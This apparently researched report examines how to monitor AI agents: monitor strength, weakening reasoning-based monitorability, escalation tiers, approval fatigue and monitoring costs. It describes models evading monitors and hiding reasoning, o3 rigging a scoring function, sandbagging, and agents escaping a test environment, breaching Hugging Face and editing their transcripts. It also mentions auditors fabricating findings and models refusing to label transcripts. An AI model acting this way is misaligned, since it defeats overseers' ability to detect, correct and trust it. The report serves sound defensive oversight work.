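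A second copy of the coding subagent's model would understand the code as well as the first does. But if the first copy overlooked the delay because of a gap in its training, the second probably would too. If the first left the weakness there on purpose, the second might have the same reason to approve it.

According to the AI Security Institute, it is typical to use one frontier agent to monitor another. This is sensible if the main dangers are carelessness and planted instructions, because a second copy starts afresh and the team can withhold the text that misled the first. A similar model is a much poorer safeguard against a fault that comes from training.

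Teams can partly make up for a monitor's weakness by giving it more computing power to reason with. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this made a weak monitor better at reviewing a strong agent, and that the improvement was greater when the monitor could also read the agent's reasoning.

A team can also narrow the gap by changing the agent. The same study found that a smaller model that reasons for longer could match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing overall. For the login page, a slower coding subagent that the monitor can follow may be better than a quick one that it can't.

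### Ways to help a weaker monitor

One proposal is to use several different monitors, so that one catches what another misses. The monitors could come from different developers or examine different evidence. Monitors from different developers may still miss the same things, however, since many models are trained on similar text.

A team can test this by running both monitors on the same staged attacks. The team should choose the second monitor for the attacks it catches that the first misses, even if its overall score is slightly worse.

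Access to the agent's reasoning can help a weaker monitor because an intention is often easier to recognise than its technical result. The monitor may miss a dangerous change to the login code but flag a note in the agent's reasoning that the change will let an outsider in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, recommends reading such reasoning in addition to using other safety methods, because this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and later changes to how developers build models could make it impossible.

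An activation probe reads the agent's internal signals instead of what it writes, so it might detect deception even if nobody reviewing the code could see what was wrong. But the team needs examples of deception to train the probe, and if they are all staged, it may learn to recognise staged examples instead of deception. The team also has to train and test the probe again for each new model, because the internal signals are different. A company that rents a model through the internet usually can't see these signals.

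The fourth answer is to give strong models work that is easier to check than to produce. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* used two of Anthropic's strongest models to help generate its theorems and proofs, and a proof-checking program called Isabelle verified every proof. Isabelle couldn't have invented the proofs, but it can check each step without being as capable as the models.

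The researchers still had to compare every definition and theorem in the paper with its formal version, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. Most of an agent's work also has no formal statement to prove. For example, "the login page is secure" is too vague for a proof checker, and ordinary software tests cover only the problems somebody thought of.

A team can sometimes make part of a task checkable. For example, it could require the coding subagent to supply a test showing that the page refuses an eleventh password attempt, and have a separate program run the test. *SPA* makes plans checkable by limiting the planning language so that software can trace where data will go before the agent acts. In this way, the security engineers' methods can help with a model that nobody trusts to be honest, because the checker never has to rely on the model's account of its own plan.

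### Which signals are weakening

AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to AISI's December 2026 publications, monitors are still useful, but some of the evidence they depend on is getting worse.

The decline was expected. *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report from May 2026 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had described how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. By December, pre-release tests of new models showed that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated", according to Taylor and colleagues.

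The largest published change is in what models can solve without written reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model tested could solve only problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

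A weaker monitor can read an agent's plan if the agent has to write out its reasoning to plan something difficult. But if the agent can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing anything, a short plan may never appear in the trajectory. The result comes from mathematics problems, which are not the same as planning to misuse a password, so it doesn't show how much misbehaviour monitors now miss.

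AISI also found that newer models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, recent models evaded a monitor more often than earlier models did when it had access only to their actions.

According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked fall in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

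OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests why this is happening. Models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more without written reasoning, and some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Later training by trial and error, or on text that other models wrote, can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI says that measuring these two abilities is an imperfect substitute for measuring monitorability, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

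If getting better at predicting text also lets models do more without written reasoning, developers are making monitoring harder as a side effect of ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls for every leading developer to publish how the two abilities are related in its models. An organisation choosing a monitor could use such figures to judge how long its current method is likely to work.

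AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. A weak monitor may therefore remain adequate for catching long, complicated misbehaviour while becoming less reliable at catching a single harmful edit.

### What would justify calling a monitor trusted

A team should call a monitor trusted only for a particular job. It might trust a small model to notice when the release subagent ships a version that no engineer approved, because that only requires comparing two version numbers. It might not trust the same model to find subtle flaws in login code, which may require more expertise than the model has.

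To show that a monitor works, developers need to know how many harmful actions it misses. Real examples are scarce, so they stage attacks. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed anywhere from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method used to generate them.

More staged attacks don't solve this problem if they all come from the same method, because even a perfect score would apply only to attacks of that kind. The team would learn more from several groups of attacks by people and models that work differently. It should then judge the monitor by its score on the group where it does worst, since the average depends on how many easy attacks the test includes. Even that score may be too optimistic, because AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that staged attacks resemble harmful activity in real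 use.

Evidence of honesty is harder to get, because a deceptive model has a reason to behave well in a test. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of the runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes good behaviour in a test less convincing, although considering the possibility is not deception.

The best argument for choosing a weaker monitor is that a model that can do little without writing its reasoning down would struggle to plan a deception that left no trace. AISI's mathematics test could help a team choose a monitor as well as assess an agent. Other things equal, a model that scored six minutes would be easier to trust than one that scored 40, although it might understand less of the agent's work.

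The team can also test the monitor on staged misconduct by different models, including copies of itself. If it reports its copies less often than other models for equally serious acts, it should not review them. Equal treatment is some evidence of fairness, though a capable monitor might recognise the test.

An honest monitor needs protection from outsiders too, because the trajectory it reads may contain a planted instruction to approve everything. The team can treat it like Willison's quarantined model by giving it no tools and accepting only answers from a fixed list, such as "allow", "block" or "ask a person". The monitor could still give the wrong answer, but it couldn't take an action of its own or pass the instruction on.

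Trust in the monitor should also lapse when the agent changes. If the team upgrades the coding subagent and keeps the old monitor, the monitor may no longer be able to judge the work it reviews. The team should repeat its staged attacks with the new agent, because it measured the monitor's miss rate with the old one.

### Why more review may add little

Extra reviews of a powerful agent help only if they can find something new. Let h be the share of harmful actions that a monitor can recognise at all, and c its chance of catching one of those in a single review. If its mistakes on recognisable actions are independent, the share it catches in n reviews is:

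h × (1 − (1 − c)^n)

The result never exceeds h, however large n becomes. The table uses invented numbers, with c = 0.5 throughout. The weak monitor can recognise 40% of the harmful actions and the better one 80%. In the last column, two weak monitors with unrelated blind spots split the reviews equally.

| Reviews of each action | One weak monitor | One better monitor | Two different weak monitors |
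|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 75% | 51% |
| 8 | 39.8% | 79.7% | 61% |

Increasing the weak monitor's reviews from four to eight catches only 2.3% more of the harmful actions. Giving two of the original four reviews to a different weak monitor instead catches 13.5% more. A single review by the better monitor catches 40%, which the weak one could not exceed with any number of reviews.

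Letting a monitor reason for longer differs from repeating the same review because the monitor can work out consequences that it missed on a quick reading. This may increase h, as the results in *Monitoring Monitorability* suggest. A team can test this by giving the monitor more time on attacks that it missed. If it still misses them, more time is unlikely to help.

A team should therefore test its monitor on an agent's new powers before granting them. If the monitor keeps missing dangerous changes to the login code, the team could split the work into smaller edits that the monitor can follow, or give the work to a less capable coding model. If neither works, an engineer who understands the code should approve those changes before the release subagent can ship them.

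## How escalation tiers work and how many alarms people can handle

An engineer can carefully check changes to the login code only if few enough reach her. A company with thousands of agents produces far more activity than its staff could read. Escalation tiers filter this activity in stages. A check that uses little compute examines everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more, which passes on fewer, until a handful reach a person.

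### From the first signal to a person

In October 2026, OpenAI described monitoring its own agents with four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. Layer 0 uses activation probes, layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's work, layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and layer 3 is a further automated investigation. The system is meant to let responders intervene before an incident gets worse.

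The software team could build a small version in the same order. Suppose the coding subagent is fixing the login page and starts searching settings files for passwords. The table gives an invented example of how the case might move up the tiers. OpenAI's own triggers and powers to stop an agent may differ.

| Layer | What it examines | What sends the case upward | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
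| Activation probes | Internal signals at every step | A score above a set threshold | Nobody yet |
| Model reviewer | The steps around the search, and the engineer's request | The search has no clear link to the request | Software pauses the run if the reviewer raises a flag |
| Investigative agent | The whole trajectory and the files it touched | No innocent explanation turns up | Software keeps the run paused |
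| Automated investigation | Other runs that used the same model, files or credentials | Signs of harm, or the same behaviour elsewhere | Software suspends the shared credential |
| Human response | A short report with links to the evidence | Not applicable | The engineer on duty ends the run or lets it continue |

A probe produces only a score, so it can't distinguish a theft from a legitimate search for an expired password that the engineer wants replaced. The reviewer can tell them apart because it has the engineer's request. The investigative agent can also open the settings file and check whether the subagent used what it found.

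Probes are the newest part of such a system. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, which is cheating to get a high score without doing the task properly. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time. A probe for cheating won't necessarily react to an agent innocently following a stranger's planted instruction, so the first layer may need several probes.

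OpenAI's earlier monitor raised only about seven moderate alerts a day, or roughly 1,000 over five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand says these went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. If the monitor examined 20 million trajectories in that time, it raised one alert per 20,000, and a false alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 1,300 alerts a day. The low number could mean that the agents behaved well and the monitor was accurate, or that OpenAI set the threshold high and missed problems.

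To find out which, a company has to look for cases its system missed. OpenAI tests the current system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors.

In the best-known recorded incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning, which it deployed only later, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have given a person plenty of time to act. But an incident is easier to catch after it has been studied, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of attack.

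### Suspicion and the type of action

Escalation depends on suspicion, while an approval gate depends on what the agent is about to do. If the release subagent needs approval for every release, the engineer gets a request even when nothing seems wrong. If it has escalation tiers instead, she hears about a release only when a monitor finds something odd.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode instead uses a classifier to look for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the classifier blocks an action, Anthropic says, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user directly.

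Release gates and escalation miss different problems. A gate would not catch the coding subagent's password search, because reading files is permitted and routine, but escalation might. If the subagent has put a subtle flaw in the login page and no monitor detects it, escalation lets the release through, whereas with a gate an engineer at least sees the release first.

Gates produce more requests when agents do more gated work, while escalation produces more alerts when agents do more work of any kind or when someone makes the monitor more sensitive.

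### A million runs and ten bad ones

Suppose a company's agents complete one million runs a day, of which ten are seriously bad. The first layer of monitoring catches 95% of bad runs and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. It therefore passes on an average of 9.5 bad runs and about 10,000 harmless ones each day. Only about one flag in 1,050 is real, even though the monitor classifies 99% of runs correctly.

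Spending ten minutes on each flag would take almost 1,670 hours a day. If each reviewer read carefully for six hours a day, that would require 278 reviewers.

A second layer with the same rates would catch 95% of the 9.5 bad runs, or about nine, and flag 1% of the 10,000 harmless ones, or 100.

| Stage | Bad runs remaining | Harmless runs remaining | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
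| After the first layer | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After the second layer | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| After a third layer | 8.6 | 1 | 90% |

Three people could now read all 109 cases at ten minutes each. If a proper investigation takes half an hour, the company needs nine people. Two people could investigate only 24 cases a day, so the backlog would grow by 85 a day. After a week, an alert about a live attack could be waiting behind almost 600 others.

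A third layer removes nearly all the remaining false alarms but also discards another bad run about every two days. Later layers can only discard cases the first one flagged, so the system can never catch more bad runs than its first layer does, which is a reason to make the first layer very sensitive and use later ones to remove false alarms. If the first layer caught 99% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, the second would forward 9.4 bad runs and 500 false alarms a day.

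A company can send first-layer flags from privileged agents straight to people, skipping the second layer. Suppose 10,000 of the million runs come from agents that can release software or move money. Skipping the second layer for these runs would add at most 100 false alarms a day and avoid that layer's misses. Doing this for every agent would add nearly 10,000 false alarms a day. People can handle the extra alarms from privileged agents in this example because there are few such agents.

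### When the layers make the same mistakes

The second layer's good result depends on an assumption. The chance that both layers flag a harmless run is:

P(first flags) × P(second flags, given that the first did)

The calculation used 1% for both terms. But 1% is the second layer's false alarm rate on harmless runs in general, and that layer receives only the runs that the first layer flagged. Its false alarm rate on flagged harmless runs is also 1% only if the two layers' errors are independent.

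The two layers' false alarms often won't be independent. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to replace an expired password in 40 services. The agent searches many files for the old password and then edits them, which sets off a probe and may also be flagged by a model that reads the trajectory. The next table shows how the number of false alarms changes if the second layer tends to flag the same harmless actions as the first.

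| Chance that the second layer flags a harmless run the first has flagged | False alarms passed on | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The company should therefore measure the second layer on runs the first has flagged. There are about 10,000 of these a day, and if people checked a few hundred, that would give a usable estimate.

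Misses are harder to measure, because a bad run that the first layer fails to flag never reaches the second. The company could send 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs a day to its best reviewer, but in this example the sample would include a missed bad run only about once in five years. So the company also has to stage attacks and count how many the first layer misses.

Layers are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. A probe reads internal signals, while a reviewer and an investigative agent may both rely on the trajectory, so both can go wrong if it is misleading. According to METR's investigation, which Henry quotes, agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to alter their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful alterations, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could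 not rule out better ones it had missed. Monitors should read a copy of the transcript that the agent cannot edit.

An honest transcript can mislead a reviewer too. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used to analyse the incident, often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. If several layers of review do this, an agent's confident excuse could get past all of them. The AI Security Institute found that written reasoning is becoming less informative, which would simultaneously weaken every layer that depends on it.

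Henry takes this as an argument for examining the model's internal computations. The investigators had no evidence from inside the model, and by the time they arrived they couldn't query the main model involved. But he also cites a December 2025 assessment in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models doing long agentic tasks. Probes are a promising source of independent evidence, but a company still has to test whether they make different errors than a reviewer does.

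### How well AI auditors perform

Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI models as reviewers in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. They used MALT, METR's collection of transcripts in which frontier models attempt software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson reran METR's earlier test with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

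The transcripts included two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging (when a model hides what it can do). In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 was given a programming problem, noticed that it shared a software library with the grading program, and edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass. Every auditor caught this, which is unsurprising because o3 had explained the trick in its reasoning.

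OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that, with the false alarm rate set at 5%, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, while detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%. The sandbagging was artificial. Researchers typically produce it by telling a model to sabotage its work and then deleting that instruction from its reasoning, so a model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

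OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which would make two alerts in five real. At a 5% false alarm rate and a 98% catch rate, that ratio holds only if about 3.3% of runs are bad. If only ten runs in a million were bad, the same auditor would raise roughly 5,100 false alarms for each real catch.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case when that is essential, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate works because a company can correct for known errors. If an auditor flags a share f of runs, catches a share t of bad ones and falsely flags a share a of harmless ones, the share of bad runs is:

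(f − a) / (t − a)

If the auditor flags 98% of bad runs (t) and 5% of good ones (a), and it flags 8.1% of all runs, then about 3.3% of runs are bad. This estimate doesn't require knowing which runs are bad. But the method fails for very rare problems. With ten bad runs in a million, the auditor would flag 5.0009% of runs. If its actual false alarm rate were 5.01% instead of 5%, the formula would give 118 bad runs in a million, almost twelve times the actual number.

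Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson kept METR's prompt to make the results comparable, and suspect that a different prompt would have worked. A company building a tiered system should still decide in advance what happens when a reviewer refuses. If software treats a missing answer as "nothing found", the most worrying transcripts could be the ones it fails to escalate.

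Better training could improve auditors, but the wrong reward makes them worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. A right-or-wrong reward led it to state conclusions it hadn't established.

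Training worked when a judge compared pairs of investigations and some of the models under investigation had nothing to hide. With such models in half of its training, the small auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and did very well on a separate measure of avoiding false alarms. These were audits of models before release, and live monitoring may be different. Even so, a company that judges its investigative agent by how many problems it reports encourages false alarms.

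The deepest investigations are practical for only a few cases. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and still warned that its analysis agents might have made errors it hadn't caught.

### Approval fatigue

Approval gates depend on people reading the requests rather than on a monitor's accuracy. In March 2026, developers were approving 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026). The developer site Hyrax, citing Anthropic's data, reports that the figure was 97% by August. The two figures may cover different groups of users, so the difference doesn't show that people became less careful.

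A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are inattentive, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic's test with planted commands is much better evidence, because the testers should have refused every planted command but refused only 13.6%. They also became less vigilant as they worked, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Hyrax reports that people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

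Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company whose engineers found that the overall burden of permissions noticeably declined after auto mode replaced most of these requests. One of them had started 2,425 sessions since December. His team found that about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a refusal by the classifier, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier has a real effect.

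The 10% figure alone isn't enough to tell how much harm the classifier prevented, because some refusals are false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one mistaken refusal, so false alarms alone could account for the figure. To find out how much harm was prevented, the company would have to check a sample of the refusals.

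### Whether another approval adds scrutiny

Many proposals require human approval for agents with wide privileges. Whether this increases real scrutiny depends on how many requests the person already gets.

Suppose the engineer approves three releases a day, and the team then decides that, because the release subagent is so powerful, she should also approve its routine steps, such as copying files and running tests. A dangerous release might now come after 50 other requests. If she behaved like Anthropic's testers, these extra requests would cut her chance of blocking it from about 17% to about 5%.

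A second approver helps less than it seems to. If two people each block 13.6% of dangerous commands and their errors are independent, together they block about 25%. The classifier alone blocked 89%, and adding one of these people after it would raise the total to only 90.5%. The gain may be even smaller, because the commands a classifier misses may be the ones that look most ordinary, and because people may look less carefully once they know software has already checked.

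The kind of request matters too. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they don't like it, so these rates don't measure how well people notice danger. They do suggest that people read plans, which arrive once, before the work starts, and describe something the user cares about.

Requiring an extra approval for a privileged agent is worthwhile if the requests are rare and the person approving understands the decision and has enough time to make it. Requiring a person to approve every step a powerful agent takes mostly produces a record of approvals. That record has some value because it names who was responsible, and the wait gives slower monitors time to finish. However, a company could get both benefits from a log and an automatic delay.

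### Fewer gates, batches, displays and holds

The simplest remedy is to remove gates that rarely stop anything harmful. If the coding subagent works in a sandbox, its mistakes stay there, so the team can drop approval for most of its commands. Anthropic calls this approach safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. If the configuration takes too long, people may switch off the permission checks altogether. Removing a gate can also let through a series of steps that each look harmless but together do harm, so a monitor still has to examine the ungated actions.

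Batch review lets a person examine related actions together. An engineer who reads all of an agent's edits at the end of the day may notice that one moved the limit on password attempts to a settings file and another removed it from that file. If the edits had arrived as separate requests hours apart, she might have approved both. But batch review works only for actions that the team can still undo at the time of the review, and a reviewer may be as tempted to skim a batch of 200 edits as 200 separate requests.

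ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* goes further and proposes that people audit the rules and guardrails that govern agents instead of individual transactions. In its example, a person reviewing a 10,000-line agent log will miss a deviation of 0.05 millimetres that software comparing measurements will catch. But an agent can do harm while following every rule, and people who never read individual cases won't learn that a rule is missing.

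Better displays can help with the decisions that remain. A request that reads "Release version 4.12?" gives the engineer almost nothing to judge. A useful request would show what she originally asked for next to a list of changes, mark those that affect passwords or customer data, and say whether she can undo the release. Ordinary software should compile this from the records where it can, because the agent's own summary may leave out the change that matters. It is unclear how much displays help on their own. Plans are easier to read than permission requests, but users also see fewer of them, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show how much each difference matters.

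An automatic hold pauses the agent as soon as a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, and a person decides afterwards what to do. The main argument for it is speed. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, who told a security conference that a human in the loop is "just too slow" against an attack by agents, when a breach can take as little as thirty seconds. He was talking about defending against outside attackers, and Google sells security products, but a company's own agent can do damage just as fast.

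With holds, false alarms take up agents' time instead of people's. In the example with a million runs, a hold at the first layer would stop 10,000 harmless runs a day. If each waited 20 minutes, the company would lose over 3,300 hours of agent time. A hold after the second layer would stop only about 100, but the agent could act before that layer finished its check. The company could hold privileged agents at the first layer and the others at the second. With 10,000 privileged runs a day, the first layer would then stop about 100 harmless runs.

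Some work is dangerous to interrupt. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some records may exist in neither place. The team should choose safe stopping points in advance, such as just before the move begins. It also has to decide what happens if nobody responds to a hold. For a release, the safe choice is to keep the old version running until someone responds. But an outsider who learns what triggers a hold could block an urgent repair by planting suspicious text in bug reports, so an engineer needs a way to ship the repair herself.

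## What it costs to monitor the most capable component

Monitoring takes computing power and human attention, adds delay, and exposes sensitive data to more readers. It also wastes the agent's working time when a hold stops the agent by mistake. All five drawbacks can be greatest for the agent that runs on the strongest model, which in many systems is the orchestrator.

### Five costs that can rise with the model

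The compute needed for monitoring depends on how much text the monitor reads and how much compute it uses per token. A strong agent may increase both. It can work longer without help, which makes its trajectories longer. If the monitor rereads the whole trajectory before every action, the total number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the run's length. In a run of 100 steps, each 1,000 tokens long, the agent produces 100,000 tokens and the monitor reads about 5 million. A run of 1,000 such steps produces ten times as much text, but the monitor reads about a hundred times as much, or 500 million tokens. Caching, which stores the results of earlier reading, avoids much of this repetition.

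The price per token also rises if only a strong monitor can understand the work. A small model may be enough to check the reading subagent's summaries, but the orchestrator's plan for a new login system may need a reviewer that costs as much to run as the orchestrator.

The delay from monitoring also adds up. A two-second check before each of 1,000 steps adds about 33 minutes to a run. The team can let harmless steps run before their checks finish, but any step the team may want to block has to wait. While the orchestrator waits, its subagents may be idle too.

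Human review is expensive for a different reason: few people can check the strongest model's work. If a change to the login code takes a senior engineer two hours to review at $150 an hour, one review costs $300, fifteen times the $20 assumed in the allocation rule.

Long runs also have more false stops. If false alarms are independent and occur at auto mode's rate of 0.4%, a run of 50 harmless actions has an 18% chance of at least one false stop, and a run of 500 has an 87% chance.

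Of all the burdens of monitoring, the risk of exposing sensitive data is the hardest to express in money. To judge an orchestrator's decisions, a monitor may need the customer records and source code that its subagents found, and these could leak through each additional reader. Transcripts from a developer's newest model can also reveal how the developer built it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, describes a compromise with OpenAI. The investigators worked with unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's premises and quoted more than 100 snippets of the agents' reasoning in a private report. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 of these, to protect its intellectual property.

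### What Anthropic's classifiers cost to run

The most detailed public figures on the computing used for monitoring are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block conversations about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, even though its developers had built the classifiers from a smaller model to save money. The classifiers also made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of the conversations in a random sample of 5,000.

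Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The table shows each design's computing cost relative to that of the oldest, which they set at 100.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier for the user's messages, another for the model's answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads messages and answers together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
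| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| An activation probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

Reading both sides of a conversation together cost 50% more, but it more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses. Using the small classifier as a first check then made the system much cheaper, because it passed on only about 10% of traffic. The classifier still had to read everything and accounted for about 77% of that system's cost, so any large further saving had to come from making the first check cheaper.

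A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses signals that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In a month-long trial, a probe passed 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic to a classifier.

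The table compares the designs with one another, so the 3.5 doesn't mean that monitoring added 3.5% to the cost of running Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts that overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It also reports an 87% drop in mistaken refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The improvement looks much smaller in the paper's own comparison, where the oldest design refused only 0.073% of queries. The counts of serious weaknesses are too low to rank the three newer designs reliably.

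These overheads don't include testing. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the probe-based system, about a year of full-time work for one person. Each new model needs a new probe, so a developer would have to repeat at least some of this testing.

The percentage overhead of monitoring also depends on the price of the monitored model. A classifier check that costs $1 adds 1% to a task that costs $100 on a large model, but 5% if a smaller model does the same task for $20. The strongest model may therefore have the lowest percentage overhead, if a small classifier can still judge its work.

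Probes could help keep the cost of monitoring low. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model it protected, with almost no extra computation. If that ratio held for larger models, the size of the classifier a probe could replace would grow with the model.

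These results all concern filtering misuse, in which a user tries to get harmful information from the model. Detecting an agent's own misconduct is probably more expensive. A monitor can often recognise instructions for making a nerve agent from a few paragraphs, and they are dangerous whoever asked for them. To judge whether the coding subagent should have deleted a limit on password attempts, a monitor needs to know what the engineer requested, perhaps hundreds of steps earlier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with classifiers, whereas many transcripts from the Hugging Face incident ran to millions. The 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a company would pay to find out whether its orchestrator had overstepped its instructions.

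### Probes or a second model

Goodfire's probes for reward hacking are closer to what an agent's operator needs because they detect the agent's own cheating. Goodfire calls the alternative, using a second language model to judge the first one's work, "slow and prohibitively expensive". The company sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in that comparison.

Goodfire's main example is an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents, which involved 481 million transcripts. The cost of having a model read them all depends on their length. The estimates here assume a price of $1 per million tokens. If each transcript were 2,000 tokens long, reading all 962 billion tokens once would cost about $1 million, which a leading developer could pay. If each were a million tokens long, it would cost $481 million. Goodfire's description is therefore fair for very long transcripts but exaggerated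 for short ones, unless the model costs much more than assumed.

A company can also combine the two methods, as OpenAI does when it runs activation probes before its model reviewer. The savings depend on how often the probe flags something. Anthropic's system was cheap because only 5.5% of traffic went past the first stage. When Goodfire tested three leading open models on three agent benchmarks, it measured reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. A perfect probe would have flagged at least half of all the runs, so the reviewer would have cost at least half as much as one that read every run.

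With so much cheating, it may be better to act on the probe's signal directly. Goodfire suggests pausing the run, or finding and repairing the faulty tasks that encourage models to cheat. The company would have to accept the probe's false alarms, which a second check would otherwise remove. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their classifiers did. The combined system should save more on ordinary work, which probably tempts agents to cheat less often than benchmarks do.

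### The bill for investigating the Hugging Face incident

METR used roughly $400,000 in API credits (prepaid access to OpenAI's models). Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also spent six days at OpenAI. If divided equally, the credits come to around $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts, although some of the credits were spent on experiments and on the agents' 70,000 messages and files.

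The transcripts alone contained as much text as roughly 10,000 novels, according to Semafor. A person reading one novel's worth a day would need about 27 years to finish. METR says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI.

The work required more than credits. OpenAI raised METR's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, but the model's filters against cyber misuse interfered, so OpenAI provided access without them. A reviewing model capable enough to understand an attack may therefore have to run with fewer safeguards than the model ordinary users get, which makes the reviewer more dangerous.

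The investigators then had to check well over a thousand pages that their analysis agents had written. One agent had missed a large amount of data, and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators deliberately. Using a second strong model from another developer as a reviewer might have reduced this risk, but it would have cost more and given another company's model access to OpenAI's secrets.

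The figure of $300 per transcript comes from METR's reconstruction of how hundreds of agents had cooperated over several days. A live monitor only has to notice that something is wrong and alert someone, so the figure shouldn't be used as the price of routine monitoring. It is more useful as an estimate of what a company may have to spend investigating after its monitoring has failed, in addition to the damage.

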